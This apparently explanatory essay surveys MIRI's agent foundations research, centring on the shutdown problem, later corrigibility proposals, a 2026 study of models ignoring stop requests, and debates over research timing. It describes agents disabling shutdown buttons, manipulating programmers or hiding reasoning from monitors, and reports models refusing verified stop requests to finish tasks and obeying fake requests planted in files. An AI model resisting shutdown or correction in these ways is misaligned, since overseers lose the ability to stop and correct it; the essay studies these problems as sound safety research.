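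They also assume people will make mistakes in early systems. The original version called mistakes in "the initial version" inevitable. So they expected people to run a flawed AI and then repair it, which works only if the AI allows the repair.

The remaining assumption is that people can't safely delegate certain problems to AI. An AI with a reason to deceive its programmers is a bad choice to design safeguards against deception. Computer vision is safer to delegate, because almost any AI would benefit from seeing better, whatever its goals. People could avoid having to trust an AI's proofs about safety by checking them with an ordinary program, but that wouldn't show whether the theorems use the right definition of safety. Soares and Fallenstein thought people had to understand exactly what they were asking for before they delegated the work.

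None of these assumptions specifies how fast AI will improve or how many projects will build it. The term "intelligence explosion" appears only in a footnote to the remark that AI may do much of the work of building better AI. The phrase "decisive advantage" appears once, in a warning that an AI whose programmers punish it for tampering with its own reward might behave well only until it was strong enough to ignore them.

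Soares was more explicit about power in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). He argued that general intelligence exists, that AI could far surpass people, that very intelligent AI would shape the future, and that it would not be beneficial by default. The third claim depends on whether an AI could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage. He called this the most uncertain of his claims but still expected the answer to be a clear "yes". He thought the advantage could come quickly and that either the AI or its operators might hold it.

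In a second post for MIRI, he wrote that "trial and error alone won't cut it" for a superintelligent agent, and that MIRI made no strong claims about how quickly AI would reach superintelligence. MIRI looked for problems that nobody could solve even when they were made much easier, such as by assuming unlimited computing power. He compared this to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer is fast enough to do that, but programmers can learn from the description what a practical chess program has to approximate.

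### The shutdown problem

The agenda's best-known problem is how to give an agent a goal without also giving it a reason to resist being switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
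4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose an agent values normal operation at 10 and shutdown at 2, and expects its programmers to press the button with probability *p*. If it leaves the button alone, its expected value is

10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p*

If disabling the button uses up *c*, the agent ends up with 10 − *c*, so it gains by disabling the button whenever *c* is less than 8*p*, where *p* is the chance of a press. If that chance is 50%, the agent gains whenever *c* is less than 4. This is true even if the agent doesn't fear shutdown or value its own survival.

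The obvious repair is to add 8 to the value of shutdown. Both outcomes are then worth 10, and the agent has no incentive to influence which one occurs. The correction has to be exact. If the programmers add 12, shutdown is worth 14, and the agent gains from having the button pressed. If it couldn't reach the button itself, it might do something harmful so that people would press it.

A fixed bonus of 8 also stops working when circumstances change. If the agent has a stroke of luck and normal operation becomes worth 50, it again has a reason to prevent shutdown. Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University developed, recalculates the bonus for every action *a*:

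bonus(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | button not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | button pressed; *a*]

Here *U*<sub>N</sub> is the value the agent gets from its normal goal, *U*<sub>S</sub> is the value it gets from shutting down properly, and E is the average it expects. In the example, the bonus is 10 − 2 = 8. According to *Utility indifference*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong's proposal was the first technical one for any part of the corrigibility problem, and it didn't succeed.

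### What indifference leaves unsolved

An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software for a set of cranes, and adding a function that stops them safely on shutdown lowers its utility by 0.1. Without the function, the cranes would keep moving after a shutdown, an outcome the programmers rate at −90.

| | With the stop function | Without it |
|---|---|---|
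| Normal operation | 9.9 | 10 |
| Shutdown, before the bonus | 2 | −90 |
| Bonus | 7.9 | 100 |
| Shutdown, after the bonus | 9.9 | 10 |

The agent leaves the function out to save 0.1 because the bonus fully compensates it for the disaster. A larger penalty doesn't help, since the bonus grows by the same amount. Leaving the function out violates the fourth requirement, and Soares and colleagues thought the problem would be hard to fix because the compensation is central to the technique.

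They found another failure, which they called managing the news. Suppose an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the bonus makes shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands. In a more serious setting, the agent might arrange its own shutdown after every disappointing result, or stop its programmers from shutting it down after good ones.

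Other simple repairs fail too. Programmers could penalise deception, but the agent would still gain by misleading them in ways the penalty didn't cover. They could also make the agent unsure of its goal so that it would learn from people, but it might still resist correction. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

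"Corrigibility" says that it is easy to make a weak agent shut down when someone presses a button. The problem begins when the agent can consider disabling the button, manipulating its programmers or building a successor that has no button. Whether the problem arises depends on the agent's abilities, regardless of how long it took to build.

### Later proposals

"The Off-Switch Game" (2017) describes an agent that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It accepts shutdown because the person's decision to switch it off is evidence that continuing would probably be a mistake. However, this works only if the agent already aims to serve that person, and giving it that aim is most of the alignment problem.

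*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley 2024) proves three theorems that cover more kinds of agent than the 2015 results did. One shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control whether someone presses its shutdown button later. Patience helps an agent run long projects, so the agents people most want to build may also be the hardest to shut down.

Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents that have no preference between outcomes of different lengths. Such an agent tries to do well whether its life is short or long, but won't give anything up to change which one it gets. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds, and the agents learned to behave almost exactly as intended. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this makes agents less useful, because an agent offered one coin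 in a short game and a thousand in a longer one still chooses between them at random.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements across a broad class of situations. Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are so far apart that success at the task can never compensate for a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that this works, and that the chance of failure stays bounded if the agent learns each score with only a small error. However, no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible, although a check over a fixed number of steps is possible.

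*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts by letting the agent refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty. Suppose the agent can either walk straight to a target or first detour to disable its shutdown signal.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Make the detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
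| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Make the detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The new goal scores each route as if the agent will refuse shutdown, and adds a bonus of 0.1 if it accepts. Going straight and accepting shutdown now scores highest. The agent also considers only this immediate score, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for the future. Hudson reports that the method meets four of the five requirements, and that an extension covers successors. The method worked in grid worlds, and a version written into the prompts of language models made them much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

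Hudson's method works only if tampering lowers the agent's score at least slightly, because otherwise a detour would score as well as the direct route. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a similar condition for an earlier design. If pressing or disabling the button helped a car-making agent produce more cars, the agent would do it, so engineers should design the button so that interfering with it takes a lot of resources.

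These results are progress on the 2015 problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as unsolved, but it cites only the 2015 paper for this claim. The harder step now is applying the mathematics to trained models. A theorem about an agent with a certain goal is useful only if developers can give a neural network that goal and confirm that the network has it.

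### How current models respond to shutdown

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked seven models to respond. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Claude Fable 5 almost always complied. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

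Some models refused even after checking the signature, which accounted for 61% of the failures in the developer sessions. They often wrote that they wanted to finish the task, which resembles the incentive in the shutdown problem. But they had also received conflicting instructions, to complete the work and to stop, and none of the tests gave them a way to disable a button or deceive anyone over a long period.

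Without the signature check, Fable 5 ignored 23% of the stop requests on the command-line tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored 4%, but it obeyed 26 of 32 fake requests that Biyani and colleagues hid in files. A corrigible agent has to know whom to obey, but the 2015 model assumes this by using a button.

Thorstad thinks we can infer little about catastrophe from this kind of evidence. In one earlier experiment, three leading models kept working through a shutdown warning about nine times in ten, but Google DeepMind researchers found that clearer instructions removed the behaviour entirely. He compares an AI to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent that cares somewhat about people would likewise treat an urgent request to stop as a reason to stop. This is a fair objection to inferring from the theorems that AI will resist shutdown, since they show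 which agents would resist but not whether training produces such agents.

### Trusting a smarter successor

Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably build an AI that then improved itself or designed a better one, as companies have since begun to do. The final system would be only as safe as the judgement of the AI that approved it. That AI can't predict everything its successor will do, because if it could, the successor wouldn't be smarter, so it has to rely on general reasons for trusting the successor. They called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.

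Formal logic gives the clearest version of the problem. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Before it can approve the successor, it must prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe. In general, for any statement P, it needs

if T proves P, then P is true

Löb's theorem states that if a formal system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" for some P, then T can already prove P itself. So if T could prove this sentence for every P, it could prove everything, including that 1 equals 2 and that a lethal action is safe. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own reliability, and the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

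The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system, because T can prove that some weaker systems are reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor. Each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, even though people want AI to become more capable.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that this might look like a peculiarity of formal logic, since a practical AI will mostly reason with probabilities. They answered that similar obstacles had appeared in early probabilistic systems, and reported partial solutions in simplified models. The obstacle doesn't stop developers today, because they test each new model and have no proofs about it. But it shows that an AI may have no simple argument for trusting a system like itself.

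### Logic, decisions and the agent's place in the world

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. Whether a particular 300-digit number is prime follows from arithmetic, but a person who hasn't done the calculation can reasonably call it unlikely. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive way to assign starting probabilities to mathematical statements, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved early on that no computer could even approximate it. In 2016 MIRI researchers introduced logical induction, an algorithm that prices mathematical statements as a betting market would. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm is much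 too slow for practical use, but it gave the field a definition of reasoning well under logical uncertainty.

The agenda's work on decision theory concerns what it means for one action to be the best available. The standard problem case is an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent using ordinary causal reasoning treats its copy's choice as fixed and concludes that defecting always gains 1, so both defect and get 1. But the copies run the same program and must choose alike, so cooperating would have given each 2. What an agent should assume is much less clear when the other program is only similar, or makes the same choice 98% of the time.

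When Soares and Fallenstein wrote, the best result was from Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who studied programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One simple design cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, which can be proved using Löb's theorem, and a program that always defects can't exploit them.

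Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of learning from observations, in which the learner considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The learner is outside the environment and receives data from it. No computer can run the full method, so none of the environments it considers can contain the learner. An agent that reasoned this way could predict a flood in its own server room without recognising that the flood would stop it from thinking. Soares and Fallenstein had no equivalent of Solomonoff's method for an agent inside the world, and listed the problem as open.

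A related difficulty is how to connect a goal to the agent's model of the world. Soares asked how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible, and said nobody knew. The programmer can define diamond as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. But if the computer later replaces its atomic model with one based on quantum fields, it needs a way to find the carbon in the new model.

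The agenda's last topic is value learning, or how an AI could learn from examples what people want. If the examples label happy people as good and suffering people as bad, an AI might conclude that people value smiling, human-shaped objects, and build animatronic dolls. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that would notice such ambiguities and ask about them.

### Which premises each problem needs

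These problems remain interesting as mathematics whatever happens to AI, but the table shows only whether people would still have a safety reason to solve each one before building very capable AI.

| Problem | If progress is slow | If many developers are level | If nobody gains DSA | If people can correct every failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less is at stake | No, though this may assume a solution |
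| Vingean reflection | Yes, but people can check more | Yes | Yes, but less is at stake | No |
| Logical uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less is at stake | No |
| Decision theory | Yes | Yes, perhaps more than otherwise | Yes | No |
| Naturalized induction | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less is at stake | No |
| Value learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Slow progress doesn't remove the incentive in the shutdown problem. In the calculation with 10 and 2, the agent gains as much by disabling its button whether it took a week or thirty years to build. More time does let people try remedies on weaker systems, which might produce a practical solution before anyone has a theoretical one, and that is a reason to rely less on theory.

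The entry for Vingean reflection is easier to dispute, because a slow takeoff would help more with this problem than with the other five. If each new AI is only slightly better than the last, people can examine every step and might not need an AI's judgement about its successor at all. But the risk of losing the original aims grows with each step. If each of twenty successors has an independent 95% chance of keeping its maker's aims, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. People would have to catch most of these changes themselves, which becomes harder once the systems are much more capable than people.

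Parity between developers would mean that a dozen companies, instead of one, had to solve corrigibility by making their own AIs accept correction, though other companies' AIs might restrain one that refused to shut down. Decision theory could matter more in such a world, because AIs that read or predict one another's behaviour would often face something like the game between copies. Success in decision theory would also carry a risk, because the reasoning that lets two programs cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma could help AIs from rival companies cooperate against people.

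Without a decisive strategic advantage, an AI that resists shutdown can't keep control of the world, but it could still copy itself to other machines, damage a power grid or release a pathogen before anyone stopped it. Value learning and decision theory are still a plain "yes" because many AIs with slightly wrong goals, or many that bargain badly, could do great harm even if none of them could take over.

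If people could correct every failure, they could build AI by trial and error and develop the theory afterwards, as engineers have often done. The "partly" for value learning is there because people must recognise a failure before they can correct it. An AI that gives people what they ask for while slowly making their lives worse may never make an obvious error.

The claim that people don't need a theory of corrigibility if they can correct every failure is nearly circular. If they can do so because the AIs are too weak to resist, they don't need the theory. But if the AIs are strong enough to resist, people can correct them only because the AIs accept correction, so somebody has already solved the problem, by theory or by training. A developer who plans to fix mistakes later is therefore relying on a solution from the first day the AI could refuse correction.

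## Hanson's 2017 argument for waiting

Robin Hanson argued in 2017 that most research on AI risk could wait, because AI strong enough to refuse correction might be decades or centuries away. Someone can accept this argument and still think such an AI would be dangerous. Hanson thought the main reason to hurry was the chance of a foom, in which one small project's AI quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

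### Organisations as a model for AI

Hanson compared AI systems to organisations. A large company or national government is more powerful than any individual and, in his view, smarter. The people who run it have good reason to keep control, because if they lose it they may also lose their investment and face lawsuits or retaliation. Everyone else relies on law, competition, social norms and politics to keep the organisation in check. People can sue a company that harms them, stop buying from it or vote for politicians who will restrain it, all without understanding how it works inside. Hanson saw no reason these methods would stop working when organisations contain AI.

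He admitted that they sometimes fail, as wars and revolutions show. Each generation also loses control of the world to the next. Some people want present-day humans to keep control over all their successors, including artificial ones, but Hanson thought this would be very hard and might not be worth doing.

A foom would defeat these restraints, so Hanson agreed that if one might happen soon, people should work now on safe initial designs. Otherwise, he expected the first troublesome AIs to be weak. Researchers could then study real systems, with more money and better tools, and use well-behaved AIs to help control the others.

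Organisations stay under control partly because they depend on people who can refuse to cooperate, which the comparison leaves out. An organisation that runs mostly on AI has fewer such people.

### Reasons to hurry without a foom

The computer engineer Wei Dai drafted a reply in August 2017 and published it in 2019 as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. He gave four reasons to work on alignment urgently even if no single AI ever takes over:

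- Property rights probably won't protect people from AIs that are far more capable than they are, even if many AIs share the power.
- Making an AI aligned, and keeping it aligned, adds to the cost of building and running it. If the first human-level AIs aren't aligned, aligned ones may never catch up.
- AIs will control a growing share of the economy. The change may seem slow to them but quick to people, who could be left with a very small share before they solve alignment.
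- Superintelligent AIs could invent very effective propaganda, cults and philosophical arguments. Dai wrote that even if his property were secure, he didn't know how he would secure his mind.

None of these reasons requires a local takeoff. Speed matters most to the argument about propaganda, because Dai feared that superintelligence might arrive soon after human-level AI had made the difficulty of alignment obvious. The argument about cost would apply even if progress took a century, as long as aligned AIs had to compete with cheaper ones.

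Hanson answered in the comments that a few people should keep watch for signs of trouble, but others were asking for much more. He distrusted calls for funding from people who would receive it. Dai pointed out that Christiano, who considered the work urgent though he didn't think a foom very likely, was spending his own money on other people's alignment research.

They also disagreed about dates. Christiano had given a 15% chance that AI would make human labour obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. The ten years haven't passed, and AI hasn't made human labour obsolete so far. But Hanson also wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) wasn't "remotely close", and that claim looks worse now that some forecasters expect an AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers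 in 2027.

### Whether resources can replace time

Hanson's case for waiting assumes both that advanced AI is far off and that a large effort later can replace a small effort now. He wrote that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". Money saved today also grows. At a real return of 5% a year, a dollar becomes about $4.30 in thirty years.

Several readers doubted that research works this way. One noted that some sciences had received a thousand times the resources without progressing a thousand times as fast. This reader suggested that the remaining problems may be harder, that progress may depend on a few exceptional people who would have done the work anyway, or that researchers in a crowded field may struggle to find one another's best ideas. Another added that people need years of training before they can start on specialised problems.

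One commenter put alignment in the same category as inventing general relativity or proving the Poincaré conjecture. The commenter argued that fifty mediocre physicists couldn't have replaced Einstein, and that having fifty Einsteins wouldn't have made the discovery fifty times as fast. Someone else replied that most people at MIRI shared this view.

A reader with software experience guessed that a team's output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. The reader made an exception for problems that need one breakthrough that a small team could make. If many teams try independently, the chance of success each year is roughly proportional to the number of teams. The table applies both ideas to invented numbers, using base-10 logarithms and teams of five that each have a 1% chance of the breakthrough every year.

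| | 10 researchers for 20 years | 1,000 researchers for 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | 200 researcher-years | 5,000 researcher-years |
| Output by the logarithmic rule | 20 | 15 |
| Chance that some team finds the breakthrough | 33% | Almost 100% |

The late effort achieves less under the logarithmic rule, despite doing 25 times as much work. Waiting looks far better if the teams are independent. Real research teams are somewhere in between, because they read the same papers and tend to get stuck in the same places. Progress on a theory that needs several breakthroughs, each building on the last, is closer to the logarithmic rule.

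Dai also questioned the investment argument. A researcher who does nothing today doesn't produce an extra researcher in thirty years. A donor can save money, but if the danger becomes obvious, plenty of other donors will arrive, and there will be a shortage of people able to do the work. He told donors that their savings would add little to such a large pool of money.

Another commenter used the prospect of more money later to argue for preparing for a foom now. Suppose that a gradual takeoff would give enough warning to attract ten times as much funding. If an extra dollar does a tenth as much good in a pool ten times as large, a dollar spent today on the foom case does more expected good whenever

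10*p* > 1 − *p*

where *p* is the probability of a foom. The threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. In 2008 Hanson had put the chance of a sudden takeover by a single AI below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%, so this rule would tell each of them to do what he already favoured.

Hanson thought the choice between waiting and starting depended on whether people would get enough warning to move resources to the problem, and not directly on how fast takeoff was. Waiting could still be reasonable if the change were rapid but everyone saw it coming, and might not be if it were slow but gave no recognisable signs.

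### Importance, timing and method

A problem can be important without being urgent, and even when it is both, a particular way of working on it can be a waste of time. Hanson mostly disputed the timing of alignment research, but part of his exchange with Dai was about method. Dai thought the safest approaches required answers to hard philosophical questions, which might take a century even if people began at once, so ten years' warning would be far too short. Hanson doubted that such answers would help much. He expected researchers to do useful work once they could see "the actual form of relevant systems".

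Takeoff speed can affect the choice of method too. Buck Shlegeris argued in 2022 that if takeoff is fast, the danger will never look much more obvious than it does now, so the people who already worry about it will have to do most of the research. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will appear first in weaker systems and companies will have commercial reasons to fix them, so people who start early should look for the problems companies will miss. John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, has argued that people will probably survive in any world where trial and error works, and that research should concentrate on the worlds where it fails. On his view, slow progress may make theory less likely to be needed, but it doesn't make an unsolved theoretical problem any easier.

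### Dewey's assessment

Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, one of MIRI's main funders, wrote the most careful outside assessment of MIRI's method. *My current thoughts on MIRI's “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017) examines the attempt to describe completely, and from first principles, how an ideal agent should reason and decide. This work covers logical uncertainty, decision theory, Vingean reflection and naturalized induction, but not corrigibility or value learning, which Dewey's technical advisers found more promising.

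Dewey and his colleagues spent over a hundred hours trying to write down why MIRI thought this work was necessary. The version he found most convincing has three premises:

1. People won't be able to intervene in many plausible AI systems once those systems become capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide, developers will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
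3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

The first premise is close to the claim about a first critical try. The argument includes no claim about how fast AI will improve or how many projects will build it. Dewey agreed that people would be unable to intervene in certain advanced systems and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He mainly doubted whether MIRI's theory would prevent those mistakes.

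Dewey couldn't find a case of anyone using a complete description of this kind to design or repair a real AI system. Two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, had inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit. Open Philanthropy had also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers. Some found the work novel and impressive, but after the reviews Open Philanthropy thought the work would reduce the danger less than other technical research. Dewey allowed that MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities might explain some of this. For instance, he believed that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up.

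Dewey gave about a 20% chance that the theory, if it matured and people did little other alignment research, would significantly help developers build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought other research might succeed without it. He preferred training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. A 10% chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe can still be worth paying for, and Open Philanthropy went on funding MIRI. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year.

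Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the theory came from the possibility that advanced AI would differ from the machine learning of 2017, but the leading systems of 2026 still resemble it. They are large neural networks that companies train on human writing and then on human and automated feedback, and their developers don't describe them with MIRI's formal models. Short timelines therefore hurt the theory by leaving less time to finish it and by making the first powerful systems more like the ones it described badly.

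An employee answering questions about MIRI's fundraiser (MIRI, 2025) said that the choice between neural networks and older, hand-written AI had never been decisive for Yudkowsky. The employee argued that alignment would be hard even if people understood every part of a system, and that neural networks make it harder because developers lack that understanding. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't answer Dewey, because a change in technology could both increase the danger and make MIRI's theory less useful.

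### Zero-shot reasoning

In 2018 one supporter of the agent foundations agenda described its aim as formalising "zero-shot reasoning". This means working out a new and complicated plan and being justifiably confident that it will succeed the first time. People usually need a few failures before such a plan works. They come closest to zero-shot reasoning in mathematics, where a proof can be long and original and a computer can still check every step. Engineers do something similar when they prove that a chip or a program meets its specification. Intel adopted such methods after human checking missed a flaw in how its Pentium processor divided numbers.

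The supporter illustrated the need for proof with a plan of 20 steps. Suppose the planners think that each step has a 99.9% chance of working, so that the plan has a 98% chance. If they have overlooked something in three of the steps, and those steps really work only 80% of the time, the plan's chance of success is

0.999^17 × 0.8^3 ≈ 0.50

Thinking harder doesn't necessarily help, because the planners may share the blind spot that caused the oversight. An AI that designs a more capable successor, which then designs another, has to carry out a plan of this kind with many steps.

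This justification depends on takeoff speed much more explicitly than MIRI's 2014 agenda did. The supporter thought zero-shot reasoning would matter much less if nobody ever built an AI that "fooms", meaning one that goes through an intelligence explosion that finishes within a year. The argument doesn't require one project to outgrow the others. The supporter gave about an 85% chance that people would have to formalise zero-shot reasoning before they could build a self-improving AI and know it to be safe, but only about a 20% chance that they would have to do so before they could use AI to end the immediate danger from other AI projects. So the theory might eventually be essential even if the first dangerous systems don't require it.

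A critic who expected a slower takeoff replied that if an explosion takes a million rounds of improvement, people will have help from AIs much smarter than themselves long before it ends. The supporter agreed that speed mattered for coordination. Assuming countries could cooperate reasonably well on AGI, the supporter gave them a 50% chance of coordinating on intelligence explosions, or about 80% if takeoff was much slower.

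### What MIRI assumed about takeoff

People at MIRI often expected a fast takeoff. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a short companion to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, begins with the claim that AI able to do science and mathematics would probably vastly outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)". This goes further than Soares did in 2015, when he avoided strong claims about speed.

MIRI was much less committed on who would build AGI. In the strategy section of its fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) wrote that AGI might come from anything between a small Silicon Valley startup and a large multinational collaboration. But the route to a good outcome that it thought most likely required a careful, trustworthy and secure project with a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. The project's developers would understand what each part of their system was doing, and they would use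 a limited AI for a few scientific and engineering tasks that ended the danger from other projects. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that this described how things might go well and wasn't a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself. MIRI hoped its theory would help developers choose designs that people could understand and align.

Alignment theory therefore had to be ready well before the first dangerous AI, while developers were still choosing their designs. MIRI expected that aligning most kinds of AGI after that point would require delays of several years. Developers in close competition would find it very hard to wait that long.

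So parallel development doesn't weaken MIRI's argument that advanced AI is dangerous, but it does make MIRI's main scenario for success less plausible. That would have been a natural reason for MIRI to give up on the research.

### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI's own explanations are about time and progress. Malo Bourgon (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI's main focus on agent foundations began in 2013. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a different programme with more engineering, though it kept working on agent foundations.

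The 2017 programme was largely private. Soares described the part that most excited him as a search for practical new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on today's machine learning. At the end of 2020 he wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. It went on supporting agent foundations research on a smaller scale, though the programme's failure is sometimes taken as the end of that research.

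The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI explained in its newsletter that AI had progressed rapidly and that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) had already reported growing pessimism about whether anyone would solve alignment in time, and in December MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both at MIRI and in the wider field, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

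| Date | Decision | MIRI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Stop making the 2017 programme its main effort | Little progress, and too slow given how soon AGI might arrive |
| 2023 | Put policy and public communication ahead of research | Less hope of a technical solution in time, and more public interest in the danger |
| June 2024 | Part with the agent foundations team | Rapid AI progress, and doubt that the work would produce results in time |

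In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away AGI was. The median answer was nine years, and the mean was 14.6, partly because one researcher answered 52. Bourgon also wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected.

MIRI doesn't cite the number of competing developers in any of these statements as a reason for ending the research. It does worry about that number in its policy work, where it wants governments to keep advanced AI away from malicious or careless groups. Competition may have contributed indirectly to the decision by speeding up AI progress, but the reasons MIRI gave would apply just as well to a single fast-moving company.

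The decision puzzled some supporters, because MIRI now wants governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, and a halt would give theorists the time they lacked. In a comment on MIRI's newsletter on LessWrong (MIRI, 2024), one reader asked why MIRI wouldn't keep sponsoring research that people could use during a halt. A MIRI employee replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, although he was glad that the work existed. Soares and Yudkowsky would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people.

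### The field after MIRI

Agent foundations research has continued without a central institution. Abram Demski, a member of the departing team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he expected to continue much the same work. He studies when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties, a question that grew out of the problem of trusting a smarter successor. He also studies when people can justifiably trust an AI. He thinks confusion about basic concepts such as human values still holds AI safety back.

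Demski had become tired of secret research. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the team found a good enough result, but he never knew exactly what. He thought secrecy also slowed the work by cutting researchers off from criticism.

Some of the former team's supporters set up the Agent Foundations Field Network, but it received only small amounts of funding, and the researchers still mostly applied for money separately. Hanson was right that concern about AI would bring more resources to safety research, but very little of the increase went to agent foundations. Anyone who had postponed the theoretical work in the hope of better funding would have been disappointed.

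Researchers outside MIRI have taken up particular problems, including corrigibility. Recent work on corrigibility by Thornley, Nayebi and Hudson is more closely connected to trained systems than the 2015 paper was. This is closer to what Hanson recommended, since these researchers can see at least an early form of the systems they worry about. But their work also uses definitions and impossibility results that came from starting early.

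Theorists disagree about whether the field has connected its ideal models to real systems. One researcher said the aim was a theory of agency that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. A critic asked to see those predictions and compared the method to string theory, which studies ordinary particles by reasoning about extreme energies. He thought the field's persistent failure to make the connection was a reason to doubt that its models were relevant.

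### AI that proves theorems

AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which suggests a new version of Hanson's argument. If AI can do in a week what took a small group of theorists ten years, the theorists might as well have waited.

How much time this would have saved depends on how much of the work was proofs. Suppose researchers need twelve years to find the right definitions for a theory and eight years to prove the important results about them. If AI makes the proofs instantaneous, the work takes twelve years instead of twenty, so they could have started eight years later. The real saving might be larger, because failed proofs help researchers find better definitions. For example, Sawin and Demski's impossibility result showed that logical uncertainty needed a different approach.

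Several of MIRI's problems, such as naturalized induction, hadn't been stated precisely enough for a theorem prover to work on them. The supporter of zero-shot reasoning thought that turning vague philosophical intuitions into formal theories would be among the last tasks AI could do. This prediction may be wrong, but so far AI seems better at answering research questions than at choosing them.

Soares and Fallenstein's warning about delegation also applies here, because a program can check an AI's proofs but not whether it chose the right definitions. People who have spent years learning why simple definitions fail are better able to notice a flawed one.

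Early theoretical work cost little compared with what companies now spend on AI. MIRI's budget was between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and agent foundations received only part of it. The best argument for starting this work early is that AI able to do excellent theoretical research may arrive only shortly before dangerous AI. One commenter on MIRI's newsletter wanted agent foundations to be ready for that period. If that period lasts a few months, researchers who already have well-posed questions could put millions of AI mathematicians to work on the first day, instead of starting from nothing and using those months to decide what to ask.
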